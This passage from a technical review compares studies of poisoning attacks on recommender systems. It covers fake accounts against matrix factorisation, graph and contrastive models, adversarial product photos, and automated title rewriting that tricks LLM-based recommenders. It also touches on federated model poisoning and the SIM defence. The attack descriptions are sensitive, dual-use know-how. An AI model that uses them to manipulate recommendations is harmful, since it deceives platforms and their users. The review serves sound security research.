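Huang and colleagues' attack did better than Li and colleagues' on both NCF and WRMF, which uses a dot product. Its advantage on NeuMF in the original study was therefore not necessarily due to the nonlinear layers.

Across ten attacks and three datasets, the hit ratio was higher on WRMF than on NCF in 29 of 30 comparisons, and it was always lowest on LightGCN. This is the most consistent ordering in any of the studies. With R-Trojan, the most effective attack on each model, the gap between WRMF and NCF was large for instruments but very small for car products.

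Yang and colleagues give no pre-attack baseline for these three models, although they do for two recommenders that use reviews. The missing baselines are probably small, because the instrument data contain 900 products and, with ten places on each list, the average product reaches only 1.1 per cent of users, whichever model produces the lists. Unless the targets were unusually popular, differences before the attack cannot explain the gap between 0.2649 and 0.1495 under random profiles. Differences in tuning might explain it, since the researchers do not report how accurate the attacked models were or how much the results varied between training runs. WRMF's extra weight on clicks is another possible cause.

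Random profiles can serve as a substitute baseline for measuring how much careful profile design adds on each model. R-Trojan's hit ratio was 2.0 to 2.4 times that of random profiles on WRMF, 2.2 to 2.6 times on NCF and 3.1 to 6.8 times on LightGCN. Ranking the models by this relative gain reverses the order in the table. In absolute terms, R-Trojan added more on WRMF than on NCF for instruments, but slightly less for car products and Yelp. R-Trojan's profiles therefore kept their advantage over random ones on NCF, the nonlinear model.

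Li and colleagues' profiles raised the hit ratio above that of random profiles by 15 to 47 per cent on WRMF and by 48 to 81 per cent on LightGCN, but by only 8 to 14 per cent on NCF. The attack was designed for matrix factorisation, and it had a stronger effect on WRMF and LightGCN, which score with a dot product, than on NCF, which uses a nonlinear score. The conversion to ones and zeros cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for all three models. This is some of the best evidence that nonlinearity can weaken crafted profiles, but it concerns one attack from 2016, and the newer attacks in the same experiment show no such weakness.

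### The studies side by side

The next table ranks the models by absolute gain in hit ratio. For Yang and colleagues, the gain is the hit ratio under R-Trojan minus the hit ratio under random profiles. The *IndirectAD* rows use the larger of the paper's two attack sizes.

| Study and profiles | Dataset | Largest gain to smallest | Clean baseline | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, Tang and colleagues' attack on WRMF | MovieLens-1M | WRMF, LightGCN, BPR-MF | yes | 10 |
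| Same | Gowalla | LightGCN, WRMF, BPR-MF | yes | 10 |
| Xie and colleagues, with SharpAP | MovieLens-1M | LightGCN, WRMF, BPR-MF | yes | 10 |
| Same | Gowalla | LightGCN, BPR-MF, WRMF | yes | 10 |
| *IndirectAD* | Amazon books | WRMF, then both autoencoders | yes | not stated |
| Same | Art supplies | Mult-VAE, WRMF, ItemAE | yes | not stated |
| Same | Steam | both autoencoders, then WRMF | yes | not stated |
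| Same | MovieLens-1M | WRMF, ItemAE, Mult-VAE | yes | not stated |
| Yang and colleagues, R-Trojan | Instruments | WRMF, NCF, LightGCN | no | not stated |
| Same | Car products, Yelp | NCF, WRMF, LightGCN | no | not stated |
| *Agentic Group Shilling Attack*, bandwagon | MovieLens-100K | NeuMF, BPR-MF, LightGCN, NGCF (nearly equal) | yes | 5 |

No ranking of models by how much fake profiles affect them holds across these studies, and several rankings change within a single study when the dataset, surrogate or attack changes. LightGCN is the clearest example, with the largest gain on Gowalla and the smallest on all three of Yang and colleagues' datasets. In every study, however, the strongest profiles raised the target's hit ratio on every model, including models with a different structure from the surrogate.

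Judging by hit ratios, matrix factorisation seems more exposed than NCF. WRMF had the higher hit ratio in nearly all of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, and BPR-MF had the larger gain in eight of nine UNAttack comparisons. But neither study reported repeated training runs or the accuracy of the victim models. The 2026 preprint averaged repeated runs and included clean baselines. It found BPR-MF and NeuMF almost equally exposed, though only to simple profiles.

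## Whether graph layers and contrastive training change exposure

LightGCN has no nonlinear layer, yet it had the largest gain of any model on one dataset and the smallest on three others. Parts of a neural recommender other than nonlinear layers must therefore be able to change its exposure to fake data. Two candidates are neighbour averaging over the graph and the contrastive training used in models such as SGL and SimGCL.

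### How fake clicks travel along a graph

A fake account adds one node to the user-item graph and one edge for each item it clicks. Graph layers average the embeddings of neighbouring nodes, so the fake account's embedding becomes part of the target item's embedding. A second round of averaging spreads it to the other users who clicked that item.

Suppose real user A has clicked only a hit and real user B has clicked only the target, so no path connects A to the target. A fake account F then clicks both items, which joins the five nodes in a line:

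A – hit – F – target – B

Suppose the starting embeddings are orthogonal unit vectors, so every user-item pair scores 0. LightGCN's formula gives the two outer edges a weight of 0.71 and the two fake edges a weight of 0.5.

1. In the first round, A's embedding becomes 0.71 times the hit's. The target's becomes 0.5 times F's plus 0.71 times B's. A and the target still have nothing in common.
2. In the second round, A receives what the hit took in during the first, including part of F's embedding. The target receives part of the hit's embedding through F.

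LightGCN then averages the starting embeddings with those from both rounds. A's final embedding contains 0.24 of the hit's starting embedding and 0.12 of F's, while the target's contains 0.08 and 0.17 of the same two. This overlap raises A's score for the target from 0 to about 0.04 before any training. With the same starting embeddings, matrix factorisation would leave the score at 0 until training changed them. The example illustrates the direct term of the attacker's gradient.

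Adding more fake accounts with the same two clicks does not keep raising this score. Two accounts give 0.043 but five give 0.038, because the formula divides by the square roots of the items' audience sizes. However, the extra clicks on the hit weaken A's links to any rival items reached through it faster than they lower the target's score, so the target keeps gaining on those rivals.

Wang, Liu and Shen (2022), in *Revisiting Item Promotion in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering*, use this route without fake accounts. Their attacker persuades a few real users to interact with the target, for example by sending them vouchers, and finds which users would help most by differentiating the attack objective with respect to the edges. This calculation has no inner training problem. Wang, Liu and Shen say that matrix factorisation, unlike graph models, uses only a user's immediate neighbours. That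 is true of its input, but training can still link more distant users and items.

Averaging can also dilute fake clicks, since forty fake accounts make little difference to an item with thousands of real viewers. *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (2020) reports that the rating accuracy of two graph models fluctuated less than that of other methods as the number of fraudsters grew. This does not show that graph models resist promotion, because accuracy can stay steady while one item rises in everyone's recommendations. *Neural Graph Collaborative Filtering* (2019), which introduced NGCF, suggests that randomly dropping nodes during training makes embeddings depend less on particular users and items. This might also limit a fake account's influence, but the paper was discussing overfitting.

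### Contrastive training

A contrastive model creates two altered versions of its data, called views, and learns to recognise the same user or item in both. SGL makes its views by deleting random nodes or edges from the graph. SimGCL leaves the graph alone and adds noise to the embeddings. Each node p then has two embeddings, z′_p and z″_p, which the model scales to length 1. The usual contrastive objective, InfoNCE, looks for the embeddings that

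minimise L_cl = −Σ_p ln( exp(z′_p · z″_p / τ) / Σ_n exp(z′_p · z″_n / τ) )

where n runs over the nodes being compared, including p itself, and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the loss penalises close neighbours. The loss falls when a node's two views move together and when different nodes move apart.

For example, suppose τ = 0.2 and a user's two views have a dot product of 0.9. If the only other user has a dot product of 0.8 with the first view, the fraction is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Lowering that second dot product to 0 raises the fraction to 0.99 and cuts the loss to 0.01. The loss therefore pushes the two users apart even if they have similar tastes.

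The model trains on L_rec + ω L_cl, where L_rec is an ordinary recommendation loss, usually BPR, L_cl is the contrastive loss, and ω sets its weight. SGL and SimGCL score with a dot product, as LightGCN does.

### Why evenly spread embeddings might help an attacker

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* that this spreading makes it easier to promote an item. BPR training moves users towards the items they clicked, which are often popular, so users and popular items cluster together and obscure items end up farther away. The contrastive loss pushes every pair of nodes apart, which breaks up the cluster and leaves obscure items closer to more users. Designers value this because it reduces the bias towards popular items. But attackers usually want to promote obscure items, which no longer have to move as far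 to get close to users.

The researchers measure the spread using singular values, which show how far a set of embeddings extends along each of several perpendicular directions. Four embeddings at (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) all point roughly the same way, and their singular values are 2 and 0.2. If the four are instead spread evenly around the origin, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), both values are 1.41. The spectrum is the list of singular values sorted by size, and a flatter spectrum means the embeddings use more of the available directions.

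LightGCN's spectrum falls more steeply than those of four contrastive models on DouBan, a set of Chinese film ratings, and Epinions, a set of product reviews. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, reports the same difference on Gowalla.

Both papers also offer a proof. With N for the number of users and items together, and σ′_i and σ″_i for the singular values of the two views, they derive

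L_cl < N max_j σ′_j σ″_j − Σ_i σ′_i σ″_i + N ln N

under the assumptions that τ is 1, that the views nearly coincide and that they have the same singular vectors. Shrinking the largest singular value lowers the right-hand side, so they conclude that minimising the loss flattens the spectrum. This does not follow, because a loss can fall while a loose upper bound on it rises.

The bound is also loose. For identical views with embeddings of length 1, the loss cannot exceed ln N per node, which is about 10.6 on DouBan, but the bound is about 629 per node even with a flat spectrum in 64 dimensions. The measured spectra are therefore much better evidence than the proof.

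### The CLeaR attack

Wang, Yin and colleagues built an attack on this idea, called CLeaR. The attacker trains the model, looks for changes to the embeddings that would help the target, and chooses fake clicks to bring them about. The attack objective has two parts:

maximise L_D + α L_R

L_D rewards an even spread. It is

L_D = −‖Z v vᵀ‖ / ‖v‖², with v = ZᵀZ v_0

where Z holds all the embeddings and v_0 is a random list of numbers. Multiplying v_0 by ZᵀZ turns it towards the direction in which the embeddings extend furthest, so L_D rises as that direction loses its dominance. This avoids computing the singular values themselves, which is slow and numerically unstable. L_R compares the target's score with that of the last item on each user's list, and rises as the target catches up.

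For the main comparison, the researchers trained LightGCN alone and with four kinds of contrastive training. They added fake accounts equal to 1 per cent of the number of real users, each with as many clicks as an average user. The ten target items came from the least popular 80 per cent. The table gives HR@50 as users per thousand, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Profiles | LightGCN | SSL4Rec | SGL | SimGCL | XSimGCL |
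|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan | Random | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| DouBan | CLeaR | 2.3 | 18.1 | 10.1 | 15.9 | 10.0 |
| Epinions | Random | 4.2 | 8.2 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 16.1 |
| Epinions | CLeaR | 9.5 | 55.6 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 47.0 |
| MovieLens-1M | Random | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| MovieLens-1M | CLeaR | 2.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Yelp | Random | 0.019 | 0.156 | 0.094 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
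| Yelp | CLeaR | 0.026 | 0.256 | 0.200 | 0.038 | 0.037 |

The full experiment used nine attacks on four datasets, and LightGCN had the lowest hit ratio in all 36 combinations. The gaps varied widely. On DouBan, the CLeaR attack reached about 7 of the 2,831 users with LightGCN and about 51 with SSL4Rec. On Yelp, even the largest figure was only 8 of 31,668 users.

The paper gives no clean baseline for LightGCN. This matters little on DouBan and Epinions, because the contrastive models recommended the targets to at most 0.2 users per thousand before the attack. Nearly all of each contrastive model's hit ratio after the attack is therefore a gain, and LightGCN's gain cannot be larger than its own hit ratio. The paper gives no clean baselines for any model on MovieLens or Yelp.

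The CLeaR attack used full knowledge of each victim model, so it could be tailored to each one. But the contrastive models were still more exposed than LightGCN when the attacker designed the profiles on LightGCN and used them against the other models. On DouBan, those profiles reached 2.1 users per thousand with LightGCN and between 8.2 and 17.1 with the contrastive models. A poor match between surrogate and victim cannot explain this difference, because LightGCN was the surrogate and was the least affected.

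It is less clear that the spread of the embeddings is the cause. Before the attack, the contrastive models hardly recommended the targets, so an even spread did not by itself put obscure items on people's lists. Wang, Yin and colleagues also ran CLeaR with only its spreading objective, L_D, and point out that this raised the hit ratio above the clean baseline. Random profiles also raised it, and they are a better comparison than the clean baseline because they too include clicks on the target.

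| HR@50 per thousand users | SSL4Rec | SGL | SimGCL | XSimGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan, random profiles | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| DouBan, spreading objective only | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Epinions, random profiles | 8.2 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 16.1 |
| Epinions, spreading objective only | 15.8 | 16.8 | 9.4 | 24.5 |

The spreading objective did better than random profiles in five cases and worse in three. If a flatter spectrum were the main reason for the vulnerability, an attack that flattens it should beat random profiles more consistently. The full attack did much better than either, but some of its figures are uncertain. For SimGCL on DouBan, the main results give 15.9 users per thousand, while the test of the separate objectives gives 9.9 for what appears to be the same setting.

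The follow-up found a much smaller advantage for CLeaR over random profiles on DouBan. With SSL4Rec, CLeaR reached 1.8 users per thousand and random profiles reached 1.5, compared with 18.1 and 1.9 in the first paper. The dataset has the same number of users, items and interactions in both papers, but the follow-up used larger embeddings and three rounds of averaging instead of two. The attack's success may therefore depend heavily on settings unrelated to the choice between contrastive and ordinary training.

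### A defence based on the spectrum

Wang, Gao and colleagues also propose a defence, spectral irregularity mitigation (SIM). It assumes that a few strong directions can describe most genuine items, whereas fake clicks tie the target to an unnaturally broad set of users and pull it out of the usual pattern. After each round of training, SIM rebuilds every item's embedding from the k strongest directions and measures the error:

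ε_i = ‖z_i − ẑ_i‖

where z_i is the item's embedding and ẑ_i the rebuilt version. It flags items whose error exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations. In the next round, an extra penalty pushes each flagged item away from the users closest to it.

The researchers tested SIM on XSimGCL under the CLeaR attack. SIM cut the hit ratio from 3.6 users per thousand to 0 on DouBan and from 1.5 to 0.3 on Gowalla, but only from 16.4 to 14.4 on Epinions. Accuracy on real users' held-out items did not fall on any of the three datasets. The researchers suggest that Epinions is so sparse that pushing items away from their closest users breaks up rare genuine matches, and that this limits how strongly SIM can act without harming recommendations.

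Another test removed the flagged items and retrained the model. The hit ratio fell to 0 on all three datasets, so SIM had flagged all ten targets on each. But on DouBan, the share of held-out items in users' top 50 was 0.129, compared with 0.149 with the full defence, so the flagged items must have included many genuine ones.

GraphRfi, the model from the 2020 fraud-detection paper, screens for suspicious users and does not use the spectrum of the item embeddings. Under CLeaR, it cut the hit ratio to 0.3 users per thousand on DouBan, 0.5 on Gowalla and 14.8 on Epinions, nearly as far as SIM did. SIM's success is therefore only weak evidence for the spectral explanation. The attacks in these tests were also not designed to evade SIM, and an attacker who knew about it could add the reconstruction error to the attack objective.

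### A second group's results

In their 2026 experiments, Xie and colleagues included SGL and SimGCL among the victim models and CLeaR among the attacks. The table gives the increase in HR@20 over each model's clean baseline, in percentage points, for profiles designed on WRMF.

| Dataset | Profiles | BPR-MF | LightGCN | SGL | SimGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Tang and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
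| MovieLens-1M | CLeaR | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| MovieLens-1M | Tang and colleagues, with SharpAP | 1.40 | 2.25 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Gowalla | Tang and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Gowalla | CLeaR | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Gowalla | Tang and colleagues, with SharpAP | 0.44 | 1.14 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Amazon books | Tang and colleagues | 0.0090 | 0.0125 | 0.0108 | 0.0521 |
| Amazon books | CLeaR | 0.0178 | 0.0235 | 0.0102 | 0.0484 |
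| Amazon books | Tang and colleagues, with SharpAP | 0.0238 | 0.0305 | 0.0313 | 0.0729 |

On MovieLens and Gowalla, neither contrastive model had a larger gain than LightGCN under any of these attacks. Some of the MovieLens results vary too much over ten runs to tell the models apart, but on Gowalla SimGCL was clearly less exposed than LightGCN. On Amazon, however, SimGCL's gain was two to four times LightGCN's, though it amounted to fewer than 40 of 52,643 users.

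Random profiles did not reproduce the earlier pattern on Gowalla either. They raised the hit ratio by 0.16 points for LightGCN, 0.08 for SimGCL and 0.02 for SGL. SimGCL's MovieLens baseline is doubtful because its clean hit ratio is 1.52 per cent in one test and 2.42 per cent in another. That difference is larger than any of its MovieLens gains in the table.

The choice of targets could explain the disagreement. Wang, Yin and colleagues promoted only obscure items, which contrastive training should help most, while Xie and colleagues drew most of their targets from the whole catalogue. But Xie and colleagues also ran a MovieLens test with separate sets of popular and unpopular targets. CLeaR raised the hit ratio of unpopular targets by nearly the same amount on both models, 0.30 points on LightGCN and 0.32 on SGL. For popular targets, the gains were 2.34 and 3.82 points. In that test, SGL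 was more exposed than LightGCN only for popular targets, which the spectral argument does not need to explain.

The two groups also used different cutoffs, the top 50 places for the first and the top 20 for the second, so an item that rose to 30th place counted only in the first group's results. The strength of the contrastive term, ω, may matter too. Wang, Yin and colleagues set it to 0.1, and a larger value would spread the embeddings more.

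### Changing one component at a time

Wang, Yin and colleagues come closest to isolating contrastive training, because their contrastive models all use LightGCN to compute embeddings. The models differ in how they create their views, however, and on Yelp the hit ratio under CLeaR was about seven times as high for SSL4Rec as for XSimGCL. Different forms of contrastive training may therefore affect exposure differently.

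Comparing BPR-MF with LightGCN nearly isolates the effect of the graph layers if both models train with the BPR objective, as they usually do. In all nine rows of Xie and colleagues' results, the attack gain was larger on LightGCN, and it was much larger on Gowalla. But in the 2026 preprint on agentic attacks, random and bandwagon profiles produced almost equal gains on the two models. Neighbour averaging may therefore increase exposure mainly to optimised profiles, although Yang and colleagues found LightGCN less exposed to such profiles than WRMF, which has a different objective.

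Comparing LightGCN with its predecessor NGCF can show what nonlinear layers add to a graph model, although NGCF also has extra weight matrices. Wang, Yin and colleagues attacked both, along with a matrix factorisation model. Their HR@50 figures, again per thousand users, have no clean baselines.

| Dataset | Profiles | Matrix factorisation | LightGCN | NGCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan | Random | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
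| DouBan | Huang and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| DouBan | CLeaR | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Epinions | Random | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Epinions | Huang and colleagues | 3.9 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Epinions | CLeaR | 6.6 | 9.5 | 10.0 |

NGCF had a higher hit ratio than LightGCN in three of the six rows, a lower one in two and the same in one. None of these gaps came close to the gap of 46 users per thousand between LightGCN and SSL4Rec under CLeaR on Epinions. None of these studies adds the graph, the nonlinear layers and the contrastive term to matrix factorisation one at a time while keeping the objective and tuning the same. Without such a test, a gap between matrix factorisation and a contrastive graph model is no evidence about nonlinearity. A gap between matrix factorisation and SGL or SimGCL cannot be such evidence even with the test, because those models have no nonlinear layer.

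## Item content, click sequences and shared weights

Matrix factorisation and NCF use only user and item IDs and clicks, so an attacker has to influence them through the click histories of fake accounts. Many neural recommenders also use an item's picture or title, or the order of a user's clicks, and some train on updates sent from users' devices. Each of these gives an attacker another way to influence the model. But a model that scores with a dot product can use the same data, so nonlinearity may have little to do with the added exposure.

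### How a seller can move an item's embedding

A new item has no clicks, so matrix factorisation cannot learn a useful embedding for it. Designers call this the cold-start problem and often solve it by computing the embedding from the item's content:

score(u, i) = p_u · g(x_i)

Here x_i is a picture or description represented as numbers, and g is an encoder that turns it into an embedding. On a marketplace, the seller supplies x_i, so they can change the embedding by changing the picture, without using fake accounts or waiting for the model to be retrained.

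This works even if the encoder is linear. The score for a given user is then a weighted sum of pixel values, Σ_k w_k x_k. If the seller moves every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that helps, the score rises by

ε Σ_k |w_k|

A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values. Suppose these lie between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.001. Changing each value by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the score, is hard to notice but raises the score by 0.3 in total. A nonlinear encoder may be easier or harder to manipulate than this linear one, but the seller can influence the score either way.

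### Product photographs

Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, altered pictures of clothes and measured the effect on three recommenders:

- AlexRank compares an item's picture with pictures of the items a user already has. It uses features from AlexNet, a network trained to recognise objects, and learns no embeddings from clicks.
- VBPR is matrix factorisation with an added picture term. Leaving out parts that don't affect the ranking, its score is b_i + p_u · q_i + v_u · (E Φ(x_i)), where b_i is a learned constant for the item, Φ is a fixed image network, E is a learned table of weights and v_u is a second embedding for the user.
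- DVBPR scores with v_u · Φ(x_i) alone, but trains the image network together with the user embeddings.

VBPR is a matrix factorisation model that takes image features as an extra input. Its only nonlinear part is the network that extracts those features, and training on clicks doesn't change that network.

The data came from Amazon's men's clothing section, with 34,244 users, and Tradesy, a second-hand clothing site with 33,864 users. Liu and Larson set aside 1,000 items from each site that nobody had clicked. For each user, BPR-MF selected 1,000 candidates, and the researchers added one item from the user's held-out history and one new item. A visual recommender then ranked all 1,002.

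They simulated three kinds of dishonest seller. An insider knows the users' embeddings and changes pixels in the item's picture to raise its score across all users. An expert knows only the image encoder and changes pixels so the picture's features resemble a best-seller's. A seller with neither kind of knowledge shows the product and a best-seller together in one picture. The table gives the new items' HR@5.

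| Dataset | Picture | AlexRank | VBPR | DVBPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Original | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 |
| Amazon | Insider | 0.8296 | 0.2678 | 0.7211 |
| Amazon | Expert | 0.0036 | 0.0150 | 0.0646 |
| Amazon | Combined with best-seller | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.0181 |
| Tradesy | Original | 0.0003 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 |
| Tradesy | Insider | 0.9399 | 0.0783 | 0.2711 |
| Tradesy | Expert | 0.0002 | 0.0048 | 0.0384 |
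| Tradesy | Combined with best-seller | 0.0000 | 0.0048 | 0.0005 |

On Amazon, the insider's picture brought an average new item to about 9,100 more users with VBPR and 24,700 more with DVBPR. Liu and Larson consider this attacker unrealistic and use it to estimate the worst case. The expert's picture added about 460 users with VBPR and 2,180 with DVBPR, also without fake accounts. The combined picture added about 34 users with VBPR and 590 with DVBPR. It had little effect on Tradesy, where the chosen best-seller had a low hit ratio.

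These gains rest on the assumption that the new item is already among the candidates. Liu and Larson justify this by noting that platforms add some new items to users' lists so that those items can start collecting clicks. On a platform that doesn't, the item would first have to get through retrieval.

### Encoder, training and the size of the change

DVBPR had a higher hit ratio than VBPR in five of the six comparisons, which suggests that training the image network on clicks increases exposure. But those attacks could change each pixel value by up to 32 of its 256 levels. Liu and Larson also varied this limit for the insider attack, using 100 of the new items.

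| Largest change, in levels | VBPR, Amazon | DVBPR, Amazon | VBPR, Tradesy | DVBPR, Tradesy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2932 | 0.0049 | 0.0734 | 0.0015 |
| 8 | 0.3159 | 0.0391 | 0.0755 | 0.0194 |
| 16 | 0.3498 | 0.3706 | 0.0815 | 0.1116 |
| 32 | 0.3599 | 0.7039 | 0.0842 | 0.2731 |

With the smallest changes, VBPR's hit ratio on Amazon was about 60 times DVBPR's. The order reversed between 8 and 16 levels on both datasets, so which model is more exposed depends on how visible a change the seller will risk. The expert attack showed no such reversal. On Amazon, its hit ratio was slightly higher on DVBPR even at 4 and 8 levels.

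The insider attacks on the two models also differed. The attacker maximised the sum of users' scores when attacking VBPR and the sum of the exponentials of those scores when attacking DVBPR, which gives more weight to users who already score the item highly. In the main test on Tradesy, the attack on VBPR raised the hit ratio but lowered the average score, which it was meant to raise. The search may have worked badly there, in which case the table understates VBPR's exposure.

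A third model, AMR, helps to separate the effect of the encoder from that of the training. It uses VBPR's scoring formula and fixed image features, but its training adds small disturbances to the model's parameters so that it learns to cope with them. Under the insider attack, its hit ratio was 0.7476 on Amazon and 0.2858 on Tradesy, close to DVBPR's and roughly three times VBPR's. Changing only the training therefore raised the hit ratio about as much as replacing the fixed encoder with a trained one. Liu and Larson also found signs that shorter embeddings made both VBPR and DVBPR more exposed. Embedding length, like the training method, is a design choice unrelated to nonlinearity.

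AlexRank was the most exposed of the three main models to the insider on both datasets but the least exposed to the expert. The ranking of the models therefore depends on the attacker, as it also depended on the set of fake profiles.

*Towards Robust Recommenders* (2020) reports image attacks that worked even when the visual part of the model played only a minor role in the ranking. An attacker can also combine altered images with user interactions, as *AUV-Fusion* (2025) does.

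### Titles given to language models

Some recommenders use a language model as the encoder. Its input is text containing the titles of items a user has clicked, and often the title of a candidate item. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) altered the titles of a random tenth of the items in three Amazon catalogues (sports goods, beauty products and toys). The attacker could not inspect the model but could query it repeatedly, so an automated search could keep the changes that raised an item's score. The most effective method replaced three or four words in a title with similar ones, after about 84 to 104 queries per item.

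The researchers compared this with several fake-account attacks on RecFormer, a model that computes every item's embedding from text. The table gives HR@50 as users per thousand, averaged over the target items.

| Attack | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.89 | 4.49 | 4.22 |
| Random profiles | 2.95 | 4.02 | 4.22 |
| Bandwagon profiles | 2.99 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| Leg-UP profiles | 2.99 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
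| Altered titles | 10.74 | 18.86 | 17.25 |

In RecFormer, altered titles roughly quadrupled the hit ratio, while fake accounts barely changed it and sometimes lowered it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's reliance on text. RecFormer also doesn't learn a separate embedding for each item, so fake clicks can change only the weights it uses for every item, which are trained on far more real clicks than fake ones.

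A recommender that is unusually resistant to fake accounts can therefore still be unusually exposed to sellers. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, though. If the fake accounts had to promote a tenth of the catalogue at once, they put only a small part of their effort into each target, whereas the search worked on each title separately.

Wording that appeals to people was much less effective than wording found by automated search. For RecFormer without any training on the catalogue in question, adding generic praise to titles lowered the hit ratio by about 15 per cent for sports and beauty and left it unchanged for toys. Asking another language model to make the titles more attractive raised it by 4 to 27 per cent, while the best automated search raised it by 409 to 520 per cent. After RecFormer was trained on the catalogue, the search raised the hit ratio by 272 to 320 per cent,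 so training considerably changed the exposure of a single architecture.

The effect of the altered titles also depended on the encoder. Zhang and colleagues tested titles optimised for one model on another. Titles optimised for either TALLRec or CoLLM, which both use the language model LLaMA, also worked on the other. In the beauty catalogue, for instance, titles optimised for CoLLM raised TALLRec's average predicted probability that a user would like the item from 0.159 to 0.211. RecFormer uses a different language model, Longformer. Titles optimised for TALLRec or CoLLM lowered the items' hit ratio on RecFormer in all three catalogues, and titles optimised for RecFormer lowered the predicted probabilities on the other two models.

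All three models are nonlinear, so nonlinearity cannot explain why the attack transferred in some cases and not others. Altered titles transferred less reliably than fake profiles, which usually keep some of their effect on a different model. One likely reason is that a fake profile adds a link between items that any collaborative model can learn, while the effect of an altered title depends on how one language model represents particular words.

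Other studies have manipulated item descriptions in related systems. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that small edits to film descriptions could promote obscure films and demote popular ones when a language model retrieved the candidates. *StealthRank* reports a similar effect on language models' rankings. Fake reviews, such as those R-Trojan generates, are also text, but an attacker needs accounts to post them.

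Zhang and colleagues did not attack any factor models. The image results suggest that matrix factorisation with text features would also be vulnerable to manipulation, because VBPR's dot product did not protect it once a seller could change the features.

### The order of clicks

A transformer computes a user's embedding from recent clicks, so recommendations can change during a visit even though the model's weights stay the same. Suppose a user has clicked a tent, a pair of boots and a kettle, and the model gives these items relevance scores of 0, 0 and 2 for predicting the next click. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. The kettle largely determines the next recommendations, and its influence may fade as the user clicks other things.

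Fake accounts cannot add clicks to a real user's history, but they can affect what the model learns to recommend after a click on a kettle. The simplest sequence model counts how often each item follows another. Suppose 500 real users clicked the kettle, and their next clicks were spread evenly over 100 items, five clicks each. If ten fake accounts click the kettle and then the target, the target becomes the top recommendation for anyone whose last click was the kettle. If they click the target first, it gains nothing in the counts for the kettle. Matrix factorisation would treat the two fake profiles as identical because it ignores click order.

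The counting model has no network and no embeddings, so this opportunity comes from the input alone. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks* (2017) describes an attack on similarly simple recommenders, which list related items based on how often the same users visited both. The attacker has a limited number of fake visits and must choose which items to link to the target and how many visits to use for each link. The study expresses this choice as linear optimisation problems, which are much easier to solve than the nested problem for a trained model.

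A transformer can also learn narrower patterns, such as recommending the target item after a kettle only when a tent came earlier. This might help an attacker reach only campers, but a fake sequence that resembles few real histories would reach few real users.

Item content can also affect sequence models. When a language-model recommender receives a user's history as a list of titles, an altered title enters the input for everyone who has clicked that item. Zhang and colleagues also attacked P5, a language-model recommender that handles several tasks. They optimised titles for direct recommendation, where the model judges whether an item suits a user, then tested them on a second task. The average predicted score rose from 0.283 to 0.312 for beauty products and from 0.377 to 0.417 for toys. They call the second task sequential recommendation in one place and rating prediction in another,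 so it is unclear whether this result concerns click sequences.

In generative recommenders, content can also determine an item's codes. If the designer derives the codes from descriptions, a seller could rewrite a description so that the item's first code changes from that of an unpopular group to that of a popular one. If the first code's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.30 and the remaining codes have a combined probability of 0.1 in both cases, the item's probability rises from 0.002 to 0.03. Beam search could widen the difference, because it may discard the unpopular group at the first step.

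The codes could also limit the seller's influence. A small edit has no effect unless it changes the item's code, and an item that joins a popular group has to compete with the items already there. If the service assigns codes only once, later edits have no effect. These limits are inferred from the design rather than measured, and they depend more on how the service assigns codes than on whether the network is nonlinear.

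### Updates from users' devices

Federated training keeps users' clicks on their own devices. A central server stores the parameters that all users share, and each device stores its user's embedding. Training repeats three steps:

1. The server sends the shared parameters to a random selection of devices.
2. Each device uses its own clicks to calculate how the user's embedding and the shared parameters should change. It changes the user's embedding locally.
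3. The devices send their changes to the shared parameters to the server, which adds them up and applies them.

With Θ for the shared parameters, η for the step size and ∇_u for the gradient that user u's device sends, the server computes

Θ_new = Θ − η Σ_u ∇_u

Θ contains only the item embeddings in a plain factor model, but in NCF it also includes the network's weights. Rong, He and Chen (2022), in *Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios*, attacked a small NCF model on MovieLens-1M. The model had about 29,600 shared parameters in its item embeddings and only about 200 in its network, but it used the network's parameters to compute every score.

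An attacker who controls a device can send any update, including one that no set of clicks would produce. An ordinary fake click has less effect as the model learns to predict it, but the attacker can keep sending updates that promote the target. Researchers call this model poisoning because the attacker changes the model directly instead of through its training data.

The attacker still cannot see the real users' embeddings. Rong and colleagues replaced them with ten simulated users p̂_j, whose numbers they drew at random around zero. The malicious devices then send the gradient of

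L_attack = −(1/n) Σ_j ln ŷ(p̂_j, q_t)

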